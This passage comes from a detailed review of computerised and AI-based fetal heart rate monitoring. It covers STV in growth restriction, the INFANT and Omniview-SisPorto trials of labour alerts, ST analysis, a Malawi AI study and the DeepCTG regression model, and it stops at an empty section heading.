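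Steyn and Odendaal (1997), in *Routine or computerized cardiotocography in severe preeclampsia*, found the opposite effect on time. Their patients had severe pre-eclampsia before 34 weeks and had four recordings a day. Staff reading by eye stopped after ten minutes if variability was above 5 beats per minute, while recordings in the computer group continued until they met the criteria. The median recording took 20 minutes with the computer and 10 without, and 14% of the computer recordings had not met the criteria after an hour. Whether the program saves time therefore depends on how long staff would otherwise have recorded.

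In the same trial, doctors delivered 16 women in the computer group for fetal distress before labour, compared with 9 in the other group. During labour, there was 1 case of distress in the computer group and 6 in the other. Steyn and Odendaal suggest that visual reading may have missed subtle changes before labour. The totals, 17 and 15, fit the idea that doctors using the computer made some of the same diagnoses earlier, but the difference before labour could easily be chance (P = 0.14).

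### Women at low risk

All the women in Baker's three trials were at high risk, but many hospitals and clinics also monitor women who are not. *Nonsense-based CTG use* (2026), a post on Birth Small Talk, a blog critical of fetal monitoring, summarises a German study in which Hurtle and colleagues analysed insurance claims for births from 2020 to 2022. The 24,679 low-risk women had an average of 4.9 antenatal recordings, and one had 25. Only 18% had none, although the German maternity directives do not advise any.

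According to Birth Small Talk, no trial has tested antenatal CTG in low-risk women. The closest randomised evidence is on recordings made when low-risk women arrive in labour. Tome and colleagues found that these recordings did not significantly affect admissions to neonatal intensive care (risk ratio 1.07) or low Apgar scores (risk ratio 0.97). This evidence can't establish whether recordings before labour help, because they are a different use of CTG and the trials recorded only ten deaths.

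In the German data, 20.1% of low-risk women who had at least one recording had a caesarean, compared with 3.4% of those who had none. Among high-risk women, the rate was lower in those who had a recording (33.5% compared with 46.5%). These differences do not show that recordings affect the caesarean rate. Doctors who are more worried may order more tests and also operate more, and women who give birth early have less time to be tested.

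False alarms are a more predictable drawback. If a healthy fetus has a 9.3% chance of failing the Dawes–Redman criteria on each recording, as in Oxford, and the results are independent, 39% of healthy fetuses will fail at least once in five recordings. The results are probably not independent, and the fail rate at term in London was lower, about 4%. But Bhide and colleagues counted only the last recording in each pregnancy, so their figure excludes any fail followed by a successful repeat.

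### Early growth restriction

The case for computer analysis is stronger when a fetus has stopped growing properly before 32 weeks, usually because the placenta is failing. Doctors then have to weigh a possible death in the uterus against the harm of a very early birth. In *Computerized fetal heart rate analysis in early preterm fetal growth restriction*, Wolf, Gordijn and colleagues (2020) studied 367 pregnancies at an Amsterdam hospital that ended before 32 weeks in a fetal death or a caesarean before labour. Twenty fetuses died. Of the 347 babies born alive, half weighed less than 900 grams, 43% had a major complication and 8% died within four weeks.

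In fetal growth restriction, the risk of death is high enough for a modest warning sign to matter, and the disease develops slowly enough to follow with repeated recordings. Doctors combine CTG with Doppler ultrasound, which measures blood flow. Resistance in the placenta first reduces the flow in the umbilical artery between heartbeats, and later stops or reverses it. *Optimizing Fetal Surveillance in Fetal Growth Restriction* (Danciu and Simionescu, 2025) reports that a fetus typically deteriorates within about five days once this flow stops, and within two days once it reverses. A later sign is abnormal flow in the ductus venosus, a vessel that carries oxygen-rich blood from the cord towards the heart.

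Short-term variation (STV) adds information to ductus venosus flow because either can become abnormal first, so a team that relied on only one would sometimes get its warning late. Danciu and Simionescu say that abnormal flow in the ductus venosus often precedes the fall in STV or coincides with it. *Fetal Growth Restriction*, a 2026 review, says that STV falls first in half of cases.

The Trial of Randomized Umbilical and Fetal Flow in Europe (TRUFFLE) based rules for delivery on these measurements, using two sets of STV limits.

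| | Before 29 weeks | From 29 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately low STV | Below 3.5 ms | Below 4.0 ms |
| Very low STV | Below 2.6 ms | Below 3.0 ms |

In the group managed by CTG, the higher limits triggered delivery. The lower limits, together with repeated decelerations, served as a safety net. *Fetal Growth Restriction* credits TRUFFLE with showing the value of combining ductus venosus Doppler and computerised CTG when deciding on delivery.

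Later analyses have questioned how much STV contributes. Wolf and colleagues cite a secondary analysis of the TRUFFLE recordings, in which a fetus had a 5% chance each day of crossing the safety-net limits, equivalent to about 30% over a week. The changes usually came without warning, and the CTG results were not associated with asphyxia at birth, complications in the newborn or development at two years.

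The Amsterdam study tested the same limits on a larger group. Staff had read most of the traces by eye, and the researchers calculated STV afterwards from 3,295 recordings made in the last five days before delivery or death. They called a recording highly abnormal if it had very low STV or more than two decelerations an hour. A highly abnormal last recording was associated with fetal death and with asphyxia, although their definition of asphyxia included the deaths. It was not associated with major complications or with development at two years. Moderately low STV, the trigger for delivery in TRUFFLE, was not associated with any outcome.

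This conflicts with the statement in *Fetal Growth Restriction* that an STV below 3.5 has excellent accuracy for acidaemia. The selection of fetuses in the Amsterdam study may partly explain the conflict. The study left out fetuses that stayed well enough to remain in the uterus past 32 weeks, and 84% of those it included had at least a moderately abnormal last recording. A sign that nearly all the fetuses have cannot separate good outcomes from bad ones, even if it would in a wider population.

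Six of the 20 deaths in Amsterdam were unexpected. In the other 14 cases, parents and doctors had decided against a caesarean because the baby had little chance of surviving in good health. Four of the six unexpected deaths followed a highly abnormal recording made 13 to 24 hours earlier. Staff read these recordings by eye and did not act on them in time. In the other two cases, the last recording was normal, and staff did not repeat it in the 15 and 26 hours before they confirmed the death.

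Wolf and colleagues also compared outcomes by how soon the baby was born, or died, after the first highly abnormal recording.

| Time after first highly abnormal recording | Women | Fetal deaths | Newborn deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 8 hours | 114 | 0% | 10% |
| 8 to 24 hours | 55 | 13% | 9% |
| More than 24 hours | 131 | 9% | 13% |

Most of the fetal deaths in the two later groups were deaths that families and doctors had expected and chosen not to prevent, so the table is weaker evidence for immediate delivery than it appears. The more useful finding is how quickly a recording could change. The median time between a normal recording and the first highly abnormal one was 10 hours, which was also the median gap between any two recordings. The change therefore often happened from one recording to the next and may have taken much less than 10 hours.

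STV is therefore more useful for warning that a fetus may die within a day than for choosing the delivery date that gives a child the best development, for which the evidence is much weaker. The warning helps only if staff record at least daily and respond quickly. In a simulation, Wolf and colleagues found that a strict schedule of recordings combined with Doppler would have detected all the fetal deaths. However, they designed and tested the schedule on the same births, and a simulation cannot show how many of those babies would have survived an earlier delivery.

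The argument for relying on STV is even weaker after 32 weeks. Danciu and Simionescu report that STV changes less in late growth restriction, that Doppler findings in the umbilical artery and ductus venosus are often normal, and that a fetus can die suddenly despite reassuring tests. They recommend following the trend over several recordings rather than relying on one value. Programs also define and calculate STV differently, so a hospital should use the same software throughout a pregnancy and should not assume that 3.5 milliseconds on one system equals 3.5 milliseconds on another.

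### Learned models

Davis Jones and colleagues conclude from their evaluation that obstetrics urgently needs algorithms designed to find fetuses at risk, which the Dawes–Redman criteria were not designed to do. A learned model could look for combinations of features that nobody has thought to write into a rule. The CleanCTG model described earlier only repairs the signal before analysis.

One approach is to train a model to estimate a fetus's age from its heart rate. Any pregnancy with a reliable due date can be used as a training example, so developers do not need to collect cases of rare injuries. Heart rate patterns become more complex as the nervous system matures, so a fetus whose estimated age is several weeks below its actual age may be developing abnormally.

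Hoyer and colleagues recorded the magnetic field of the fetal heart for half an hour in 418 healthy fetuses between 21 and 40 weeks. This method times each beat to about a millisecond. They then fitted regression models to predict gestational age and reported R², the share of the variation in age that a model accounts for.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| STV alone | 0.20 |
| Five measures of heart rate pattern | 0.65 |
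| Quiet sleep only, with accelerations and decelerations analysed separately | 0.71 |

Adding STV to the five measures made almost no difference. The best single measures included the complexity of the rhythm and the asymmetry between rises and falls in the heart rate, neither of which the Dawes–Redman criteria use. The model for quiet sleep is particularly interesting because the Oxford program can only wait during that state. If a model could recognise a healthy fetus in quiet sleep, recordings might be shorter and fewer healthy fetuses might fail the criteria.

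The study does not show that it can, because all 418 fetuses were healthy. Nobody knows whether a sick fetus would look younger than its age or merely different. Hoyer and colleagues fitted and assessed the models on the same recordings, which inflates the models' apparent accuracy. The magnetic sensors need a shielded room, and ordinary ultrasound averages over several beats, which may blur the fine detail that the best measures depend on.

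Developers who train on birth outcomes instead face a problem found in the Oxford evaluation. Many babies born with acidaemia or a low Apgar score were well when the antepartum trace was recorded, so the label describes a problem that arose later. A model cannot learn to detect that problem from the trace, however many traces it is trained on, and may instead learn how the hospital chooses whom to monitor or induce. Cord blood results from a planned caesarean soon after the recording would make a better label, as would stillbirth within a few days, but both are much harder to collect in large numbers. Davis Jones and colleagues estimate that a prospective multicentre study of the existing algorithm would take eight to ten years to gather enough cases.

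## Trials of computer alerts during labour

INFANT, the largest trial of computer alerts during labour, randomised 47,062 women. The three trials of computer analysis before labour had 497 in total, too few to show whether it saves babies. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, found that the alerts did not improve outcomes for babies. Researchers still disagree about whether the software, how clinicians responded to it or the design of the trial explains that result.

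### What INFANT set out to test

The K2 software looked promising before the trial. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* describes an older study of 38 babies with severe asphyxia at birth. Staff had taken an average of 91 minutes to recognise a moderately abnormal trace and 128 minutes for a severely abnormal one. The Plymouth group that developed the software then ran it on recordings of past labours. In labours that ended in stillbirth, it signalled a need for action more than six hours before staff had acted, and more than two hours before experts who read the same traces. Such a test can't show whether staff would have responded to the earlier warning.

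Brocklehurst and colleagues had three hypotheses:

- A substantial share of substandard care happens because staff fail to recognise an abnormal trace.
- Better recognition of abnormal traces would reduce substandard care and poor outcomes.
- Better recognition of normal traces would reduce unnecessary intervention.

The trial ran from January 2010 to August 2013 in 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland, all of which used K2's Guardian system. Women could take part if they were at least 35 weeks pregnant with one or two babies and staff had already decided to monitor them continuously. About 60% were having their first baby, and almost 60% had their labour induced. Guardian displayed the trace for every woman but showed the software's alerts for only half of them, so the trial tested the computer's interpretation, not Guardian's display of the trace. Staff knew which group each woman was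 in, and the software gave no advice on how to respond to an alert.

The researchers also ran the software on the control group's traces, without showing staff the results, to count the alerts that would have appeared.

The National Institute for Health Research, a public body, paid for the trial. Two of the investigators held shares in K2, but their financial interest would have favoured a positive result.

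### Outcomes for babies and mothers

The analysis included 46,042 women. Most of those left out had missing or incomplete consent forms. The main outcome was a composite, meaning a baby counted as affected if any one of several things happened.

| Outcome | With alerts (23,263 babies) | Without alerts (23,351 babies) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any poor outcome | 172 | 171 | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
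| Stillbirth during labour | 1 | 2 | 0.50 (0.05–5.53) |
| Death within 28 days | 6 | 4 | 1.51 (0.42–5.33) |
| Moderate or severe encephalopathy | 18 | 21 | 0.86 (0.46–1.61) |
| Admission to a neonatal unit | 147 | 144 | 1.02 (0.81–1.29) |

Each baby appears only under its most serious outcome. Encephalopathy here means the baby needed cooling, a treatment that lowers body temperature to protect the brain. An admission counted if it lasted at least 48 hours, the baby showed signs of compromise at birth, and the baby had encephalopathy or trouble feeding or breathing.

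The researchers added the requirement for signs of compromise while the trial was running, because far more babies than expected met the original definition of an admission, and many of them had problems that oxygen shortage was unlikely to have caused. According to the trial's full report, *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2018), 529 babies among the first 29,233 births met that definition, about 14 times the expected number. Changing a main outcome during a trial can let researchers choose the definition that suits them, but the people who reviewed these cases did not know which group each baby was in, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either group.

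Other measures of the babies' condition also showed no clear difference. Metabolic acidosis occurred in 1.1% of tested babies with alerts and 1.0% without, although about 41% of babies had no usable result. Seizures occurred in 39 babies with alerts and 41 without. The most encouraging result was for very low Apgar scores (below 4 at five minutes), which occurred in 43 babies with alerts and 65 without. The trial used 99% confidence intervals for secondary outcomes because there were so many comparisons, and the interval for this one ran from 0.40 to 1.11. The difference would have been borderline significant by the usual 95% standard. One such result among dozens could easily be due to chance, especially as acidosis did not also fall.

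The alerts did not reduce caesareans either. The caesarean rate was 24.4% with alerts and 23.8% without (risk ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.99 to 1.06), which rules out a relative reduction of more than about 1%.

Staff took fetal blood samples slightly more often when they could see the alerts, from 10.3% of women compared with 9.5% in the control group. The same share of women in both groups had at least one yellow alert, but among those women the alerts came less often when staff could see them, at 0.35 an hour compared with 0.40. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have responded to an early alert, for example by reducing oxytocin, and so prevented later ones, though they had no direct evidence of this.

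### What the null result rules out

For the composite outcome, the interval excludes a reduction of more than 18% and an increase of more than 25%. The alerts could therefore have prevented at most about 1.3 poor outcomes per 1,000 births, or caused at most about 1.8. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of poor outcomes, which the result clearly excludes.

The composite is much less informative about the most serious outcomes. Of the 343 poor outcomes, 291 were admissions, 39 were encephalopathy and 13 were deaths. The control group had 27 deaths or cases of encephalopathy. If the alerts had halved that number without affecting admissions, the group with alerts would have had about 158 poor outcomes, compared with 171 in the control group. The resulting risk ratio of 0.92 is well inside the confidence interval.

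A stricter and more informative analysis counted an admission only if the baby scored at least 7, instead of 3, on the reviewers' 14-point scale of compromise. That left 28 severe outcomes with alerts and 29 without, a risk ratio of 0.97 (0.58 to 1.63). Alerts are therefore unlikely to halve severe outcomes as a group, but they could still reduce them by 40%, which would spare about one baby in 2,000. For encephalopathy alone, the data are compatible with anything from a 54% reduction to a 61% increase. Brocklehurst and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot rule out even large differences in deaths.

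The researchers also followed up some of the children to age two, using a questionnaire in which parents report on language and problem-solving. The average score was 98.0 with alerts and 97.2 without, a difference of 0.63 points after adjustment (95% interval −0.98 to 2.25). This interval excludes the 3-point difference the trial was designed to detect, which is convincing evidence against an effect of that size in the children assessed. However, the researchers sent the questionnaire only to families whose child had survived without a poor outcome at birth, and 56% returned it. The scores therefore cannot show whether alerts reduced disability among the children most at risk.

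An early count of deaths up to the age of two seemed to show a benefit, with 20 in one group and 40 in the other. This surprised the researchers because the groups had done equally well at birth. According to the full report, the difference arose because the national authority in England had mistakenly kept searching for deaths in the first batch of babies instead of the whole trial. The complete count was 29 deaths with alerts and 35 without (risk ratio 0.83, 99% interval 0.44 to 1.59).

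### Alerts in almost every labour

The software produced at least one alert in about 97% of labours, with a median of nine per labour. Most alerts were blue, the mildest grade. About 74% of women had a yellow alert and 11% had a red one.

The trial's figures set an upper limit on how well a red alert could have predicted a poor outcome. Across both groups, 4,748 women had at least one. If every one of the 343 affected babies had been among them, the positive predictive value would have been:

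343 / 4,748 = 7.2%

At least 92 or 93 of every 100 women with a red alert had a baby without a poor outcome. Two hospitals had no data on red alerts, but adding an estimate for them moves the upper limit on the share with a poor outcome only to about 7.0%. For death or encephalopathy, the upper limit is 52 out of 4,748, or 1.1%. The real values must have been lower unless the software gave a red alert in every affected labour. Some apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings, with staff delivering the baby in time. But the control group had just as many red alerts and no more poor outcomes, so the alerts can't have prevented many poor outcomes.

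Many red alerts were wrong about the trace as well as the outcome. Philip Steer, an obstetrician and one of the investigators, examined 473 readable traces that had produced a red alert and judged the last alert in each.

| What triggered the last red alert | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A valid concern about the fetus | 276 | 58% |
| The mother's heart rate | 128 | 27% |
| Accelerations misread by the software | 36 | 8% |
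| Other reasons | 33 | 7% |

If the whole trial had the same proportions, about 2,770 women had a valid last alert. Excluding the other women without missing any affected baby would raise the upper limit on the predictive value from 7% to about 12%. Comparing the trace with the mother's pulse would therefore remove many false alarms, but most red alerts would still be followed by the birth of a healthy baby.

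The researchers had planned to measure the time from the first red alert to birth, but switched to the last red alert after Steer found that the first was frequently an artefact. The median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes in both groups. That looks slow for the most severe grade of alert, although staff had no reason to hurry if the monitor had picked up the mother's pulse instead of the baby's.

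Midwives confirmed their entries in Guardian with a thumbprint, and the number of thumbprints per hour was almost identical in the two groups (4.22 and 4.21). This gave no sign that midwives left women alone more often when a computer was monitoring them, as some people had feared. Brocklehurst and colleagues interviewed midwives at 11 hospitals, who said that alarms sometimes distressed women while they were pushing. Four women withdrew from the trial because they disliked the alerts.

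### Poor recognition or poor response

The investigators asked an obstetrician, a neonatologist and a midwife to review the care in 71 of the worst cases. These were all the deaths, plus other poor outcomes in which the cord blood showed metabolic acidosis.

| Verdict on care | With alerts | Without alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not substandard | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Substandard, but made no difference to the outcome | 7 | 2 | 9 |
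| Substandard, and better care might have changed the outcome | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Substandard, and better care would probably have changed the outcome | 14 | 13 | 27 |
| Total | 35 | 36 | 71 |

Brocklehurst and colleagues reported in 2017 that 38% of these babies (the 27 cases in the fourth row) had received substandard care likely to have affected the outcome. Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018), in *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, gave a figure of 63% for the same 71 babies. The two figures are consistent because the second includes all 45 cases of substandard care, whether or not the care was likely to have affected the outcome.

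The trial report concludes that most of the preventable harm came from what staff did after recognising an abnormal trace. If so, an alert would add little, because staff already knew the trace was abnormal. This is consistent with the New Zealand readers described earlier, who failed to act on an abnormal trace more often than they failed to recognise one.

Steer and colleagues found a fault in the software too. The panel judged its reading of the trace completely valid in only 24 of the 71 cases. In 28 cases the reading scored 6 or less out of 10, mainly for these reasons:

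- It failed to recognise decelerations (15 cases).
- It failed to recognise reduced variability (7 cases).
- It failed to recognise that contractions were too frequent (5 cases).

The software had matched experts on recordings of past labours, but here it often misread the traces of the babies who most needed an accurate reading. A program whose baseline drifts down when the heart rate keeps falling would be expected to miss decelerations, but the panel's findings do not establish that this is why the software missed them.

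This weakens the claim by Steer and colleagues that better recognition is not enough to reduce substandard care. Testing that claim requires software that recognises dangerous traces better than staff do, and their own results suggest that the trial's software often did not. Similar rates of substandard care in the two groups would be expected if the alerts were unreliable in the cases that mattered, but also if the alerts were accurate and staff did not know how to respond.

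There were too few cases to distinguish between these explanations. Care was substandard in 24 of 35 cases with alerts and 21 of 36 without, a risk ratio of 1.18 with a 99% interval from 0.82 to 1.68. The reviewers also knew that every baby had done badly, which tends to make care look worse. Both problems were probably real: staff did not always act on abnormal traces they had recognised, and the software did not reliably point out the ones they had missed.

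### Criticisms of the trial's design

The most common criticism is that the same midwives and doctors looked after women in both groups. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, a review, calls the results questionable for this reason. After seeing many alerts, staff may have become better at reading traces without them, which would have improved outcomes in the control group and hidden a benefit. The review also raises the possibility of a Hawthorne effect, in which people work more carefully because they know researchers are studying them. Robert Keith, who helped to develop the software, published a comment in *The Lancet* titled "The INFANT study—a flawed design foreseen".

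Brocklehurst and colleagues had expected this objection. They reply that the only way to rule out such learning is to randomise whole hospitals instead of individual women. Too few hospitals had the Guardian system for that, and the outcomes were too rare. They also argue that some clinicians are poor at recognising patterns and do not improve with training. Those clinicians would have learned little from the alerts, so they should still have done better when the alerts were on.

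Deaths and encephalopathy were rarer in both groups than the researchers had predicted, with 0.3 deaths per 1,000 births instead of 1.05 and 0.8 cases of encephalopathy instead of 1.3. Critics would expect this if the trial had improved everyone's care, but the predictions may simply have been too high. Staff still behaved differently when the software was visible, taking more blood samples and seeing fewer repeated yellow alerts. Staff learning can explain a smaller difference between the groups, but it would have to be nearly complete to hide a large benefit when the groups had 172 and 171 cases.

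A related criticism is that the trial team taught staff to use the software but gave them no extra training in how to respond to an abnormal heart rate. AIMS, a British maternity campaign group, objected to the search for yet another technical solution and suggested more midwives, better training and support, and continuity of care instead. The researchers describe INFANT as a pragmatic trial, meaning that it tested the software as hospitals would ordinarily use it. That supports using the result to decide whether to buy the software, but the trial did not test whether the alerts would work better if staff were also trained to act on them.

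The trial protocol cites some evidence for training, from a study by Young and colleagues. At first, 74% of babies born with low Apgar scores in the study had received substandard care. After regular audit with feedback to staff, the figure fell to 23%, then rose to 32% over the following year. It fell to 9% when the hospital made training in trace interpretation compulsory. The protocol presents these results as a reason to develop software, on the grounds that hospitals cannot keep up such intensive teaching. After INFANT, they look more like a reason to find ways of keeping up the teaching, although before-and-after comparisons in one place are weak evidence.

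Other critics think the software had too little information. It ignored how long labour had lasted, how fast it was progressing and whether there was meconium, all of which affect how a clinician responds to a trace. The NIHR's *computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour does not improve outcomes*, a summary from the trial's funder, concludes that investing in a system that analyses only the heart rate does not appear to help in practice. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that the systems tested in trials mostly measured features already listed in clinical guidelines, and cite a review that compares this to adding a second evaluator with similar instructions. On this view, software needs to detect something that a trained midwife cannot see.

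Frasch, Boylan and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, a commentary with the same title as the trial report, propose recording a more finely sampled fetal ECG and an electroencephalogram, which measures the brain's electrical activity. In their animal experiments, changes in brain activity appeared at a pH of 7.20 or below. Brain activity is more directly related to the injury that staff want to prevent, but a warning that appeared at 7.20 could produce even more false alarms than K2's red alerts. More than a tenth of the babies tested in INFANT had a pH below 7.15, and most of them did not have a poor outcome. Two of the researchers had patent interests in the methods they recommend.

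### The Omniview-SisPorto trial

The other substantial trial of alerts, in five British hospitals, tested Omniview-SisPorto 3.5, which can interpret the fetal ECG as well as the heart rate. Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues planned to compare ordinary continuous monitoring with monitoring that added computer analysis and real-time alerts. The main outcome was metabolic acidosis, defined as a pH below 7.05 with a base deficit above 12 mmol/L.

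In 2017, Nunes, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues published a trial of computer alerts in 7,730 women. Metabolic acidosis occurred in 16 of 3,961 babies with alerts (0.40%) and 22 of 3,769 without (0.58%), a risk ratio of 0.69 with an interval from 0.36 to 1.31. Brocklehurst and colleagues note that the trial found no evidence of a difference.

That result is much less informative than INFANT's. The planners had assumed that 2.8% of babies in the control group would have metabolic acidosis, the rate an earlier study had found at one of the hospitals. They expected the alerts to reduce it to 1.8%. On those assumptions, the trial would have recorded about 177 cases, but it recorded 38, too few to show whether the alerts prevented a third of cases or none. At the control group's actual rate, a trial would need about 34,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the same proportional reduction.

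In INFANT, the rate of the same outcome was slightly higher with alerts, so the lower rate with alerts in the other trial may not reflect a real effect. Adding the two trials together gives 164 cases among 17,647 tested babies with alerts (9.3 per 1,000) and 153 among 17,433 without (8.8 per 1,000). This sum is only a rough check, because the trials used different programs and INFANT had results for fewer than 60% of its babies, but it shows no sign of a general benefit from alerts.

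The trial also cannot show whether adding the ECG helped, because the protocol allowed ST analysis in both groups. The trial tested only whether software should interpret the signals.

Brocklehurst and colleagues also mention a Bulgarian trial of 220 women, in which computer support seemed to reduce metabolic acidosis. At INFANT's rate, a trial of that size would include about two babies with metabolic acidosis. Unless the women were at far higher risk, the trial would have had too few cases to measure an effect.

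### ST analysis

Several other trials compared ST analysis with CTG alone. Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues based their planned sample size on a review of the first three. In that review, ST analysis reduced encephalopathy, operative deliveries and fetal blood sampling. It also reduced metabolic acidosis by about a third (risk ratio 0.64), but this result had only borderline statistical significance.

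Later trials were less favourable. The table compares the influential Swedish trial with two larger ones that followed.

| Trial | Women | Main outcome | With ST analysis | CTG alone | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2001 | 4,966 | Metabolic acidosis | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.47 (0.25–0.86) |
| Netherlands, 2010 | 5,681 | Metabolic acidosis | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.70 (0.38–1.28) |
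| United States, 2015 | 11,108 | Composite of deaths and signs of serious compromise | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.31 (0.87–1.98) |

In the American trial, led by Michael Belfort, every woman had a fetal scalp electrode and a monitor capable of ST analysis, but staff could see the ST results for only half of them. The caesarean rate was 16.9% in the group with visible results and 16.2% in the other group.

The American results may differ from the Swedish ones for several reasons. American hospitals had largely given up fetal blood sampling, whereas European doctors could use a sample to check a doubtful trace before acting. The American trial also used simpler rules, which sorted traces into green, yellow and red zones, so staff could respond differently to the same ST event. It accepted women at ordinary risk as well as high risk, which left fewer serious outcomes to prevent. It also measured a mixture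 of outcomes, some of which, such as a low Apgar score, can have causes other than oxygen shortage.

It is hard to say which of these differences mattered, because nobody randomised hospitals to one set of rules or the other. Chance may also explain part of the contrast. The Swedish trial's confidence interval includes a reduction as small as 14%, and striking first results often shrink when others repeat the experiment. The results do not divide neatly by continent either. A smaller Finnish trial found more metabolic acidosis with ST analysis than without, although the difference was not statistically significant.

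Meta-analyses have not settled whether the alerts reduce metabolic acidosis. Neilson's 2015 Cochrane review and a 2016 analysis by Blix and colleagues both pooled six trials with 26,446 women. Neilson obtained a risk ratio of 0.72 (interval 0.43 to 1.20), and Blix and colleagues obtained 0.64 (interval 0.46 to 0.88). The estimates are close, but only Neilson's interval includes no effect. Neilson's method allowed the effect to vary between trials, which widens the interval. That seems appropriate, given how much the trials differed.

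The pooled results are clearer on procedures. In Neilson's review, ST analysis reduced fetal blood sampling by about 40% and births by forceps or vacuum by about 8%, but did not reduce caesareans. The fall in sampling spares women an uncomfortable procedure in hospitals that sample often, but makes no difference in hospitals that never sample.

In 2026, Varisco and colleagues still described the evidence on ST events as conflicting and noted concerns about invasive scalp electrodes. ST analysis may prevent some metabolic acidosis under European conditions. The case for using it in hospitals that work differently is weak, and no trial has been large enough to show an effect on death or lasting injury.

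### AI-supported monitoring in Malawi

SisPorto, STAN and K2's software all remain in clinical use, according to Varisco and colleagues, while learned models are still mainly research tools. The most favourable recent report, *Can AI Augmented Fetal Monitoring Prevent Intrapartum Stillbirth and Neonatal Death*, comes from a very different setting, a hospital in Malawi that used continuous monitoring with AI support. It reports substantial reductions in stillbirths during labour and in early newborn deaths, with a small increase in caesareans.

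Computer alerts could plausibly bring a larger benefit in Malawi than in Britain. INFANT compared software with midwives and doctors who were already watching a continuous trace and could usually call for help. In a hospital with too few midwives to listen to each baby as often as guidelines recommend, a continuous monitor with an alarm may give a warning where there would otherwise be none. More babies also die during labour in low-income countries, so there are more deaths to prevent.

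But the study can't show that the AI caused the reduction. It covers one hospital, and the intervention combined continuous monitoring with software that interprets the trace, so ordinary monitors might have done as well. New equipment also often comes with training and closer supervision, which can save babies on their own. Death rates in a single hospital can also change because of staffing, referrals or chance, particularly if the hospital adopted the system after an unusually bad period. The study rightly recommends further research.

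A randomised trial would be far easier to carry out in such a setting than in Britain. At INFANT's death rate of about 0.3 per 1,000, researchers would need more than 300,000 women for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths. If 15 babies in every 1,000 died during labour or soon after birth, about 6,200 women would be enough. Randomising whole hospitals would require more women, because outcomes within a hospital tend to be alike, but staff who learned from the alerts would not also be caring for women in the comparison group. Comparing hospitals given continuous monitors alone with hospitals given the same monitors and the software would show whether the software saves babies that the monitors alone would not.

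## Models trained on birth outcomes

K2's software and Omniview-SisPorto imitate a clinician's reading, but a model can instead be trained on past births. Researchers collect old traces and record each baby's condition at birth, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its scores separate affected babies from healthy ones as well as possible. Researchers don't have to specify in advance how late a deceleration must be to count as late, so the model could in principle find the new warning signs that INFANT's critics wanted.

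Developers still have to decide what counts as an affected baby. In their 2023 review, Mendis and colleagues found that most studies used a cord pH below 7.05, while others set the cut-off at 7.10, 7.15 or 7.20. Some studies also use the Apgar score. A Japanese study of 38,073 births, *Cardiotocography-Based Experimental Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment*, counted a baby as affected if the pH was below 7.1 or the Apgar score was below 6 at one or five minutes.

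### Four measurements and one equation

*DeepCTG® 1.0* (Ben M'Barek, Jauvion and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the simplest outcome-based models. Despite its name, version 1.0 is a logistic regression rather than a deep learning model. It uses a standard formula to turn a weighted sum of its inputs into a score between 0 and 1.

The program uses the last usable 30 minutes of the trace before birth. It fills gaps of up to ten minutes with a straight line, whereas many programs fill only gaps of up to about 15 seconds. When the researchers cut the limit to one minute, the AUC hardly changed (0.764 compared with 0.760), but they had to discard 22% of the births.

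The program then estimates the baseline at each moment as a weighted median of the surrounding heart rate. A reading gets more weight if it is close in time and probably belongs to a stable stretch instead of an acceleration or deceleration. A small separate model, trained on 40 recordings that four obstetricians marked up together, estimates that probability. On 26 other recordings, the program's baseline differed from the obstetricians' by 4.75 beats per minute (bpm) on average, compared with 6.12 without the stability weighting.

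Ben M'Barek and colleagues measured 25 features and tested each one alone. The total area of the decelerations was the best predictor of a pH below 7.05, with an AUC of 0.675. The number of contractions (0.513) and the median baseline (0.511) were almost useless. The lowest and highest baselines were better predictors (0.604 and 0.613), which suggests that a shift in the baseline matters more than its usual level.

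A model with all 25 features had an AUC of 0.793 on the births used to train it but only 0.750 on births held back for checking. A gap like this is a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. With just four features, the AUC on the held-back births was 0.757, so the researchers kept those four:

p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

z = β₀ + β₁ × lowest baseline + β₂ × highest baseline + β₃ × acceleration area + β₄ × deceleration area

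The next table applies the formula to two invented fetuses. The coefficients are also invented, but their signs match the study's tests of each feature alone. Areas are in beats, so an average fall of 25 bpm for two minutes adds 50 beats.

| | Coefficient | Fetus A | Fetus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2 | | |
| Lowest baseline (bpm) | −0.04 | 138 | 135 |
| Highest baseline (bpm) | +0.04 | 142 | 160 |
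| Acceleration area (beats) | +0.005 | 20 | 60 |
| Deceleration area (beats) | +0.005 | 60 | 350 |
| z | | −1.44 | 1.05 |
| Score (p) | | 0.19 | 0.74 |

For fetus B, the decelerations add 1.75 to z, the 25-beat shift in the baseline adds 1.0 and the accelerations add 0.3. A midwife could see this breakdown next to the score and check it against the trace, which is the main advantage of such a simple model.

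Read as a probability, the score of 0.74 overstates fetus B's risk of acidaemia, because training gave the acidaemic babies as a group as much weight as the healthy ones, as if half of all babies were acidaemic. If the real share is 1%, the odds have to be divided by 99, which gives a risk of about 2.8% for fetus B and 0.2% for fetus A.

The positive coefficient for accelerations is unexpected, because guidelines treat accelerations as a sign of health. Greater variability was also associated with higher risk in this study. One possible explanation is that the program does not remove the mother's pulse, which tends to rise when she pushes. Another is that the fetal heart rate may swing more widely as birth approaches. The study tested neither explanation, so clinicians should be cautious about drawing physiological conclusions from the accelerations coefficient.

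### How DeepCTG performed at other hospitals

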